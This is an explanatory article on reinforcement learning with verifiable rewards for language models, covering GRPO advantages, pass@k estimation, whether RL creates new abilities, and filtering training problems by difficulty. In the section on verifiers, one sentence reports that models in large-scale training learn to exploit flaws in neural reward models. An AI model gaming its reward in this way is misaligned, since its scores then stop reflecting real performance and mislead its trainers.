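# Choosing training problems by difficulty, and whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

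## What do RLVR, pass rates and pass@k measure?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, such as mathematics exercises with a known final answer or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. Developers have relied heavily on RLVR for "reasoning" models, which write out a long solution before they answer.

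What a model learns from a problem depends on how hard the problem is for that model. With the usual algorithm, a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so trainers commonly leave both out. This concentrates training on things the model can already do some of the time, which is relevant to a dispute among researchers over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at those it had. Both the practice and the dispute concern the probability that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds.

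### From base model to reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

The base model is the model as it was before the reinforcement learning under study began, and it may already have had training beyond pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from pretrained models for mathematics. For programming and visual reasoning, they started from models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, because open-source developers had found training from a raw model unstable in those areas. The claim that "the base model could not do this" can therefore refer to a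 model that had already had a good deal of training.

A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training, and the verifier is the program that marks it. Before *Tulu 3* (2024), reinforcement learning on language models mostly used a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verifier and introduced the name RLVR for this method. Its verifier gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else; most later work uses 1 for a correct answer. For school and competition mathematics, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For programming, as in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it runs the code against test cases. The DeepSeek team didn't use neural reward models at this stage because models in large-scale training learn to exploit the reward models' flaws.

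This kind of verifier checks only the final answer, so a muddled argument that ends on the right number scores 1. A response scores 0 if it makes a slip in the last line of a sound argument, or if it reaches the token limit (the maximum length the trainers allow) before giving its final answer.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments in this field use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect, and then compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the extra network. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the point of comparison. (*DeepSeekMath* still scored answers with a reward model; the pairing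 with a plain verifier became common afterwards.)

Take one problem and a group of G = 8 rollouts, of which the verifier marks two correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is 0.433, and dividing by it gives the advantage of each answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

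Here r_i is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation. The advantage is +1.73 for each of the two correct answers and −0.58 for each of the six wrong ones. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct answers more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the wrong answers less probable, with a push that scales with the advantage. To keep the step small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and many trainers add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

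If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero, which is why trainers drop such problems. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case. *OR Else* (2026) notes that they also differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation changes an advantage of +1.73 to +1.62.

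*DeepSeek-R1* describes a run that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether it followed the required format. Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

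### Pass rate, pass@1 and pass@k

A problem's pass rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. The average pass rate over a set of problems is pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy. Plain RLVR maximises this average on the training problems. Its objective does not account for how the model performs when it gets many tries.

Pass@k does. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single problem

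$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model's pass rate on a problem is 0.01, it will usually fail a single attempt, but the probability that it solves the problem at least once in 256 attempts is 0.92. With a pass rate of 0.0001, that probability falls to 0.025. The table also gives the probabilities for 16 attempts, the group size in the DeepSeek run, and for 8,192, which is among the larger budgets researchers have used for evaluation.

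| Pass rate p | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 8,192 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.92 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.23 | above 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 0.56 |

Nobody knows p itself, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious way is to take the observed fraction of correct answers and put it into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this is biased, and because the formula bends, the bias runs downwards. Their alternative is now standard. Draw n answers, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

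$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k answers chosen at random from the n include no correct one. Any k of the n answers are a fair set of k tries, so the estimate is right on average. If one of 256 answers is correct, the estimator gives 0.25 for k = 64, while the obvious method gives 0.22.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires independent draws from the model and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. The second condition often fails in this literature. For instance, Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, drew 256 answers per problem and reported the curve up to k = 256. When k equals n, the estimator for each problem is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky draw can change it from 0 to 1. Averaging over many problems smooths out this noise, but it still affects claims about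 a single problem.

Pass@k depends more on how pass rates are spread across problems than on their average. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had had a pass rate of 0.288, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them, so many problems must have had pass rates close to zero. The paper shows three example problems, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

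A pass rate also depends on the prompt, the token limit and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. One of the smaller Codex models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred, because more varied answers help when only one has to be correct. Even comparing two models at the same temperature may favor one of them.

Some correct answers will also be lucky guesses when a model gets hundreds of tries at a question whose answer is a small whole number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a pass rate below 5%. At least one solution had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, excluding one they could not judge. Luck seems to account for little of the base model's score on these problems,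 though the AIME sample is tiny. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

### What "new ability" can mean

Researchers differ in what they count as a new ability when they ask whether RLVR creates one. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's reach if any of k samples solves it, with k in the hundreds or more, and ask whether training adds problems that the base model could not solve by that standard. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, classify each question separately. They call it an expansion if only the trained model solves the question within the stated number of samples, and a shrinkage if only the base model does. They count the two separately, which matters because gains and losses can cancel in an average.

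This is an odd standard for someone who wants one answer and has no verifier to pick the correct one out of a thousand. For that person, a model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries cannot solve it. On this view, the test of a new ability is reliable success on problems outside the training set, so that memorised answers cannot explain it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME result is a gain of this sort, but it doesn't show whether any problems became newly solvable. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that a rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% may come from newly solvable problems or from more reliable success on problems that were already solvable.

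Other researchers judge new ability by the structure of a model's solutions rather than by its score. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) treat new ability as combining known components into new skills. They study Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. Each solution has a structure of nested operations, so the researchers can check whether a trained model succeeds with structures that were absent from its training. *OMEGA* (2025) tests separately whether a model improves at skills it practised, combines two of them in one problem, or adopts a different kind of strategy. These distinctions are hard to draw with an ordinary benchmark, because nobody knows in enough detail what the base model has already seen.

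Researchers usually contrast sharpening with gaining a new ability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, defined sharpening formally for models that judge their own answers. In their definition, training moves probability onto high-quality answers, so that the model produces in one sample what previously took a compute-heavy search through many. In the RLVR debate, sharpening means raising the probability of solutions that the base model already produces within a practical number of samples. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of this, since its reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many answers but left pass@k unchanged.

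Wu and colleagues show that if training finds the exact optimum between earning reward and staying close to the base model, every correct answer to a problem becomes more probable by the same factor, so the relative frequencies among correct answers don't change. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by a constant that depends on how weak the penalty is for drifting from the base model. This sharpening creates no new solutions. But if the constant is 101, a pass rate of 0.0001 rises to 0.01, and the chance of at least one success in 256 tries rises from 0.025 to 0.92. An evaluator who allows 256 tries would most likely record that the base model failed the problem and the trained model solved it.

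Such jumps happen more easily when solutions are long. If a problem takes ten steps and each succeeds independently half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this effect to argue that RLVR creates new capabilities, because they define a capability by whether the model solves the given problem. Someone who looked at each step separately would call the same change sharpening.

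Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose that training elicits a capability if the base model could already produce the behaviour within finite budgets of sampling and search, and creates one if it could not. They accept that this boundary has no unique measure and shifts with the sampling method and the computing budget. It is hard to see how a stricter definition could be tested, though this looseness looks like a weakness.

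### Why a claim of novelty needs a budget

In the strict version, the base model's probability of solving the problem is zero, which no number of failed attempts can establish. After n independent failures, the pass rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. This bound is 4.6% for 64 failures and 1.2% for 256. Wu and colleagues calculate it for 8,192 failures, where it is about 0.037%.

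There is also good reason to think the probability is not zero. The softmax, the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer that the generation rules permit also has a positive probability, including the correct ones. Yue and colleagues concede that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Samplers can introduce true zeros. Many evaluations, including theirs, draw only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so a solution that needs a token outside that set cannot appear. A different sampler setting would remove these zeros.

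Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve under unlimited sampling. Taken literally, with a sampler that excludes no outputs, that set includes nearly every problem for nearly every model, so training could hardly add to it. They measured success within 64 attempts, and at that budget chance alone can produce apparent gains and losses. If two models each solve a problem with probability 0.01, each has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. About a quarter of the time the second model will appear to have gained the problem, and another quarter of the time it will appear to have lost it. Drawing fresh samples from both models on the problems where their results differ would expose most such cases.

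The number of samples per question varies widely between studies, and Wu and colleagues alone used from 256 to 16,384, depending on the comparison. A base model with a pass rate of 0.001 on a problem has a 6% chance of solving it within 64 tries and is almost certain to solve it within 8,192. If a trained model solves that problem easily, researchers will usually count it as newly solved if they draw 64 samples from the base model, and almost never if they draw 8,192.

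## Why do trainers discard problems that a model always or never solves?

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward, so the computing time spent on that group is wasted. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. The calculation uses published pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each problem. These groups waste a lot of time because rollouts take up much of a training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured 49% and 58% of step time on two workloads, and cites figures above 90% for tasks with long answers.

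Trainers discard problems that a model always or never solves because training on them is wasteful. Many trainers go further and keep only problems in a band around middle difficulty, because of how much signal a group of answers gives when the answers disagree.

### How much a mixed group teaches

Let p̂ be the share of correct answers in one group, as distinct from p, the problem's true pass rate. With rewards of 1 and 0, the group's mean reward is p̂ and its standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Putting these into the advantage formula, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) does, gives one value for every correct answer and another for every wrong one:

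$$A^{+}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A^{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

The first is zero when every answer is correct, and the second when every answer is wrong. In between, a correct answer earns more the rarer it is, but a rare success is also a small part of its group. Adding up the sizes of all the advantages takes both effects into account. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows that the total for a group of G rollouts is

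$$\sum_i |A_i| = 2G\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

This total is largest when half the answers are correct. For a group of eight, it is 8.0 with four correct answers, 6.9 with two, 5.3 with one and zero with none. One correct answer gives about two thirds of the maximum, so the total falls more between one correct answer and none than between four and one.

Some trainers use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. The total then becomes 2G p̂(1 − p̂), which also peaks at one half but falls faster on either side, so a group with one success in eight gives 44% of the maximum instead of 66%. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems. Assuming very large groups, Bay and Yearick estimate that Big-Math problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 24.7% of the total signal with the division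 and 13.9% without it.

Bay and Yearick also derive the effect on the model's parameters. Each answer has a direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that answer more probable. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the first GRPO step on a problem is exactly the average direction for the group's correct answers minus the average for its wrong ones, multiplied by √(p̂(1 − p̂)). They call this multiplier the size of the update, but the size also depends on the difference between the two averages, which can be larger for some problems than for others. A half-solved problem therefore has the largest multiplier but need not move the model the most.

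### How often a group is mixed

So far the group's answers were given. Before sampling, the trainer faces a problem with some pass rate p and has to hope for a mixed group, meaning one with at least one correct and one wrong answer. All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The last column of the table gives the average number of rollouts a trainer needs to get both outcomes on one problem. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the formula for this average, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

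| Pass rate p | Mixed, G = 8 | Mixed, G = 16 | Mixed, G = 64 | Rollouts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 12% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 99% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 3 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.99 gives a mixed group as rarely as one with 0.01.

The chance that a group gives no signal matters much more for hard problems than the shape of the advantage formula does. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, the expected multiplier per group, counting the groups that give nothing, is 0.026, against 0.46 at p = 0.5. A trainer who wants the most signal per rollout would therefore choose the problem that the model solves half the time, which gives about 18 times as much. Larger groups narrow the gap but require more rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a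 pass rate of 0.5 needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of the expected signal from an unlimited group, while one with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69.

### The learnability bound

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the same preference for the middle by another route. Like Wu and colleagues, they consider the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. With a drift penalty of strength β, this optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Bae and colleagues ask how far this optimum lies from the starting model on a given problem. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the starting model's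 pass rate is p, it comes to

$$D=\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta}$$

They then give a lower bound, which they treat as the problem's learnability:

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The right-hand side is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 0.5. The results at 0 and 1 hold without qualification. If the starting model never produces a correct answer, the optimum has no correct answers to make more likely, so it is the same as the starting model.

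The case for preferring problems the model solves about half the time is weaker. The proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1, which means a very heavy drift penalty, and it drops the higher-order terms. With a light penalty, the inequality can fail. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the exact divergence is 4.3, while the supposed lower bound is 12.5. At that β, the exact divergence peaks near p = 0.1, and even at p = 0.01 it is 5.3, higher than at p = 0.5. Light penalties do occur in practice, and the training system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has no drift penalty at all.

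The bound is best treated as an approximation for heavily penalised training. The divergence also measures only how far away the optimum is, not how many rollouts it takes to find a correct answer. That number of rollouts is the main reason to prefer problems of medium difficulty, and the mixed-group formula accounts for it directly.

### Filtering once, before training

The simplest filter runs before training. The trainer picks a model, samples several of its answers to each problem, and deletes the problems whose pass rates fall outside a chosen range. The Qwen2.5-Math team, for example, kept problems for which two to five of eight sampled answers were correct.

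Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, describe a more elaborate recipe with two models. They were building Guru, a training set covering mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (mostly predicting what a piece of code does). A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each attempted every problem 16 times. Cheng and colleagues discarded a problem in any of these cases:

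- The weak model solved it at least 15 times, so it was too easy.
- The strong model never solved it.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one.

The second and third rules are meant to remove bad problems, a purpose that has little to do with gradients. If a strong model fails 16 times out of 16, the question may be ambiguous, the recorded answer may be wrong, or the task may need a calculator or another tool that the model lacks. If the weak model does better than the strong one, Cheng and colleagues suspect that the recorded answer is wrong and that the weak model memorised it from a flawed copy of the problem in its earlier training, in which case rewarding that answer would teach the model an error.

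Two domains had extra rules based on the gap between the models' pass rates. In mathematics, where problems were plentiful, the filter also removed a problem if the strong model solved it at least 12 times out of 16 and led the weak one by no more than six. In science, where another language model marked the answers and the data were noisier, a problem stayed only if the strong model led by at least eight. If the weak model solved a problem seven times and the strong one twelve, the problem would stay in programming but not in mathematics or science. The full difficulty filter reduced Guru from 209,600 problems to 91,900, removing 54% of the mathematics problems and 89% of the science problems.

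This recipe keeps problems that the weak model never solved, provided the strong model solved them at least once (and, for science problems, often enough). The model about to be trained doesn't need to be able to solve them already, so the recipe can keep hard problems that a filter based on that model's own successes would discard.

Sixteen attempts are still few. If the strong model has a true pass rate of 0.05 on a sound problem, it fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time, and the filter treats the problem as faulty. The comparison between models is also noisy, since when both have a true pass rate of 0.5, the weak one scores higher by chance 43% of the time. Such losses probably matter little to a trainer with a huge pool of problems. But Cheng and colleagues label all the problems their strong model never solved "potentially noisy", and many of those are merely hard.

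### Filtering as the model changes

A pass rate measured before training soon goes out of date. Bae and colleagues showed this by testing other versions of the model on the batches their filter had selected during a run. The model in training had a pass rate of about half on its own batches throughout. The starting model and the finished model both had lower pass rates on the later batches than on the earlier ones, so the filter had been selecting harder problems as the model improved, which a list drawn up at the start could not have done.

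Their online filter runs within each training step. It starts with the problems the model has attempted least often, samples 16 rollouts for each, and adds a problem to the batch if its share of correct answers falls within the band. Once the batch holds 16 problems, the model updates. If the filter removed problems without replacing them, batch sizes would vary, which can make training unstable.

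The width of the band strongly affects how often hard problems are kept. With 16 rollouts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 gives a mixed group 81% of the time. Its observed pass rate falls between 0.25 and 0.75, which requires at least four correct answers, only 7% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, a filter with that band discards a group that carried signal. The gradient argument justifies dropping only unanimous groups, so the case for dropping a group with two successes in 16 has to rest on measured results, such as the better scores Bae and colleagues report for narrower bands.

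Dynamic sampling, the filter in *DAPO*, removes only unanimous groups. Each step of the system trains on 512 problems with 16 answers each. Without filtering, the number of useful groups in that batch shrinks as training goes on, because the model comes to solve more and more problems every time, and the update becomes noisier. *DAPO* prevents this as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems and sample 16 answers to each with the current model.
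2. Mark the answers and discard every group that is all right or all wrong.
3. Put the mixed groups in a buffer, and go back to the first step if the buffer is not yet full.
4. Compute the advantages and update the model.

The filter thus replaces a problem that gives no signal with a different problem. (*Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes dynamic sampling as sampling the same problem again until both outcomes appear. That would be far more expensive for hard problems, as the last column of the table above shows.)

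Generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute. *DAPO* reports that this hardly affected total training time, partly because the model needed fewer steps, and partly because the slowest few answers determine the generation time in a synchronised system anyway. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports a larger overhead, with dynamic sampling generating three to nine times more samples per batch. Some of the extra samples were in usable groups, with both right and wrong answers, that did not fit in the batch.

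### Choosing problems before sampling

As *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out, filters of this kind use compute on problems they then discard, so much recent work tries to choose problems before sampling in full. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) samples a few pilot rollouts per problem, then uses the remaining rollouts only on problems whose pilot success rate falls within a set range. It aims to keep hard problems with rare successes, since these are moving into the useful middle range of difficulty, and to drop those that are nearly mastered. But a small pilot will usually find no successes on a very hard problem. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore object to two-stage schemes in *Reinforce-Ada*, because an estimated pass rate of zero leads the algorithm to discard "the very prompts that need the most attention".

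Other methods predict the outcome without a pilot. The simplest kind keeps a running score for each problem. In one version that Xiong and colleagues describe, the trainer stores the number of attempts and successes from earlier visits. At each new visit, it shrinks both counts, because the model has changed since, and adds the latest results. To estimate the pass rate, it adds a few imaginary attempts to the record. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a problem that the model has failed eight times out of eight gets an estimated pass rate of 1/10 instead of zero, so the trainer does not discard it permanently.

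*ThinkPrior* (2026) surveys several related methods. GRESO uses a problem's reward history to predict whether its next group of attempts will be all correct or all wrong, but still samples some of the problems it expects to be uniform in case the prediction is wrong. PCL trains a second network to estimate pass rates and selects problems near 0.5, while GPS uses results on one problem to inform its predictions for others. All three need results from the model being trained, which don't exist when training begins. *ThinkPrior* fills that gap with results from other models. Such methods have to balance two aims stated in *LEEPS* (2026): filling the batch with mixed groups and continuing to try problems whose usefulness is uncertain. A method that pursues only the first aim never collects the evidence that would correct a wrong prediction.

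### A run with no successes

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes his first serious attempt at a training run, which took none of these precautions. He set a base model a task far beyond its reach, with a verifier that marked each answer right or wrong. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Every answer in every group was wrong, so more steps of the same kind would not have helped.

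Verma attributes the failure to a task that was too hard, with no easier problems to start from. The remedy was to start with an easier task and raise the difficulty gradually. Before launching a run, he now checks that early groups contain both right and wrong answers, and decides when to stop the run if it produces no such groups.

That stopping rule could easily have ended one of Verma's later runs by mistake. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics, and 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had already written the order to stop the run when he found that the model was learning steadily from the mixed groups in the other steps. Over a short stretch, this run could look identical to the earlier one, even though its model had a few successes to reinforce and the earlier model had none.

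### What zero correct out of eight can show

Every filter described here that uses the model's own rollouts requires the same judgement about a single problem, usually from only eight rollouts, which is much less evidence than 156 steps. A model with a pass rate of 0.01 on a problem fails all eight attempts 92% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.1 does so 43% of the time. Eight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a pass rate as high as 0.31.

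Suppose a pool contains 100 problems that the model cannot solve, 100 with a pass rate of 0.01 and 100 with a pass rate of 0.1. A filter that samples eight answers to each problem and drops those where all eight are wrong will remove all of the first hundred, about 92 of the second and about 43 of the third. The model can therefore solve more than half of the discarded problems some of the time.

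Real pools seem to contain many such problems. On a subset of a public mathematics collection, Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of problems with one try and 81.3% with 256. They conclude that missing signal is a statistical artefact of sampling too little, not evidence of the model's limits. This looks right for most of the problems in their test, but it is too strong as a general claim. Almost a fifth of the problems remained unsolved after 256 tries, and some of the late successes may have been guesses.

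The token limit can also cause false zeros. In one of Verma's early runs, on the number game Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout, so every group was all wrong even though the model could easily do the task. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, measured the effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using problems that a smaller model did not always solve. When they raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems with no success in eight rollouts fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. They say that having no success in eight rollouts does not establish that a model can't solve a problem.

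In the same study, across the full collection of about 78,000 problems and with a limit of 32,000 tokens, roughly 88% of groups were unanimous, but the model failed every attempt on only 6.3% of problems. It solved nearly all of the rest every time. So for a strong model on public data, a filter mostly removes problems that are too easy. The doubtful cases, which the model never solves, are a small minority of the pool.

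Small samples also distort the groups that survive. A mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its share of correct answers is never below 0.125. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, the share in surviving groups averages about 0.13, thirteen times the true value. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives formulas for the resulting error in the advantages. Without division by the standard deviation, a wrong answer to such a problem gets an average penalty of 0.13, when the true pass rate would justify 0.01. Within every mixed group, however, the total credit for correct answers equals the total penalty for wrong ones, even when only one of the eight answers is correct. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) therefore seems to overstate its conclusion that dynamic sampling does more to teach the model to avoid the wrong answers it has seen than to strengthen the rare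 correct ones.

How much a false zero matters depends on whether the model can try the problem again. Dropping an all-wrong group after sampling makes no difference to GRPO, because the group's gradient is already zero. It is a loss only for methods that can learn from such groups. Dynamic sampling also leaves the problem in the pool. If the model tries a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 on ten occasions, with eight rollouts each time, it has a 55% chance of producing at least one mixed group, and a higher chance if training on other problems has raised the pass rate in the meantime. A filter that runs once before training, also with eight rollouts, has a one-in-thirteen chance of seeing a correct answer, and otherwise removes the problem for good.

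## Does keeping only problems of medium difficulty improve training?

Only training runs can show whether a band such as 0.3 to 0.7, which drops some mixed groups as well as the unanimous ones, improves training. A band could waste fewer rollouts, so that each step takes less compute. It could teach the model more per step, so that the run needs fewer steps. Or it could leave the model with a higher score than an unfiltered run reaches with the same compute. Papers often report one of these benefits as if it implied the others.

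Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of first reaching a chosen level of quality. If generation, marking and updating follow one another, that cost is

$$\text{cost of reaching the target} = \text{steps needed} \times \text{average cost of a step}$$

Keeping only problems within a narrow range of difficulty can reduce the number of training steps needed but make each step take longer, because the trainer has to sample more problems to fill a batch. Total training time can therefore increase even when the number of steps falls.

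### Balanced and one-sided bands

Bae and colleagues ran the most direct test of difficulty thresholds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,100 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Observed pass rates kept | Average accuracy (%) |
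|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 20.2 |
| All groups, no filter | 26.3 |
| Above 0 | 24.9 |
| Above 0.2 | 25.9 |
| Above 0.4 | 23.8 |
| Below 1 | 24.2 |
| Below 0.8 | 24.8 |
| Below 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 28.1 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

(The paper prints 27.3 for the band between 0 and 1, but its five benchmark scores average 28.1.)

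Every balanced band scored higher than the unfiltered run, and every one-sided filter scored lower. Removing unanimous groups accounts for about half of the gain. Narrowing the band to 0.3–0.7 added about two points, with higher scores on three benchmarks and lower scores on the other two. The benchmarks are small enough that one more correct answer on AIME raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, so the order of the three narrowest bands means little.

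The poor scores of the one-sided filters are hard to explain. Replacing all-wrong groups with other groups should on average put more mixed groups in the batch, yet accuracy fell from 26.3% to 24.9%. Bae and colleagues suggest that balanced bands work better because they balance penalties and reinforcement, but GRPO already does this within each mixed group. Their reward also depended on format and language, so groups whose answers were all right or all wrong could still have contributed to training. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain a drop of this size and, if so, could explain much of the difference between the balanced bands too.

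Results with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, give some independent support for the narrower band. The model scored 39.6% when trained without filtering, 39.9% with unanimous groups removed, and 41.8% with only the 0.3–0.7 band kept.

Filtering once, before training, helped less than filtering at every step, which brought the 3B model to 29.8%. When Bae and colleagues filtered once, keeping problems that the starting model solved 20–80% of the time, the 3B model scored 26.3%, the same as with no filter. Using pass rates from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised the score to 28.4%.

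The runs behind these scores didn't use equal compute, since a filtered run generates more rollouts per update. Training with the 0.4–0.6 band passed the unfiltered run's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but filling its batches could take so many rollouts that training took longer overall. Sampling noise makes such a narrow band hard to fill. With 16 rollouts, a problem whose true pass rate is 0.5 lands strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for a band of 0.3–0.7. However, Bae and colleagues report that balanced filtering can overtake the unfiltered run's best score in less elapsed time, which is better evidence of efficiency than the number of updates.

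### Savings from choosing before sampling

*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents PCL, a method that predicts pass rates with a second network. On two mathematics collections, PCL found problems of medium difficulty 12.1 and 16.9 times faster than filtering by rollouts did.

Those figures describe the selection step alone, and the saving over a whole run is smaller. A summary of *Prompt Curriculum Learning* (PCL) on the website Paper Notes gives two examples. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 83.4% on the MATH500 benchmark in 14.0 hours with PCL, compared with 83.0% in 29.2 hours with plain GRPO. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 52.0% over several benchmarks in 41.8 hours with PCL, compared with 51.5% in 69.5 hours with dynamic sampling. PCL saved a lot of time in both cases, but the final scores differed by half a point or less.

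Gao and colleagues also found a batch size that best balances generation time against gradient quality, about 8,000 rollouts according to the Paper Notes summary. In smaller batches, the longest answer determines the generation time, so extra rollouts add almost no time. In larger ones, the time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. A problem the model solves about half the time needs few rollouts to produce both correct and incorrect answers, which leaves room in the batch for more problems. Some of the benefit of medium difficulty may therefore come from training on a wider variety of problems.

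Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, also prefer problems of medium difficulty and report that training was two to six times faster with no loss of accuracy. According to a notice on the paper dated September 2025, they are investigating an issue and the results may change.

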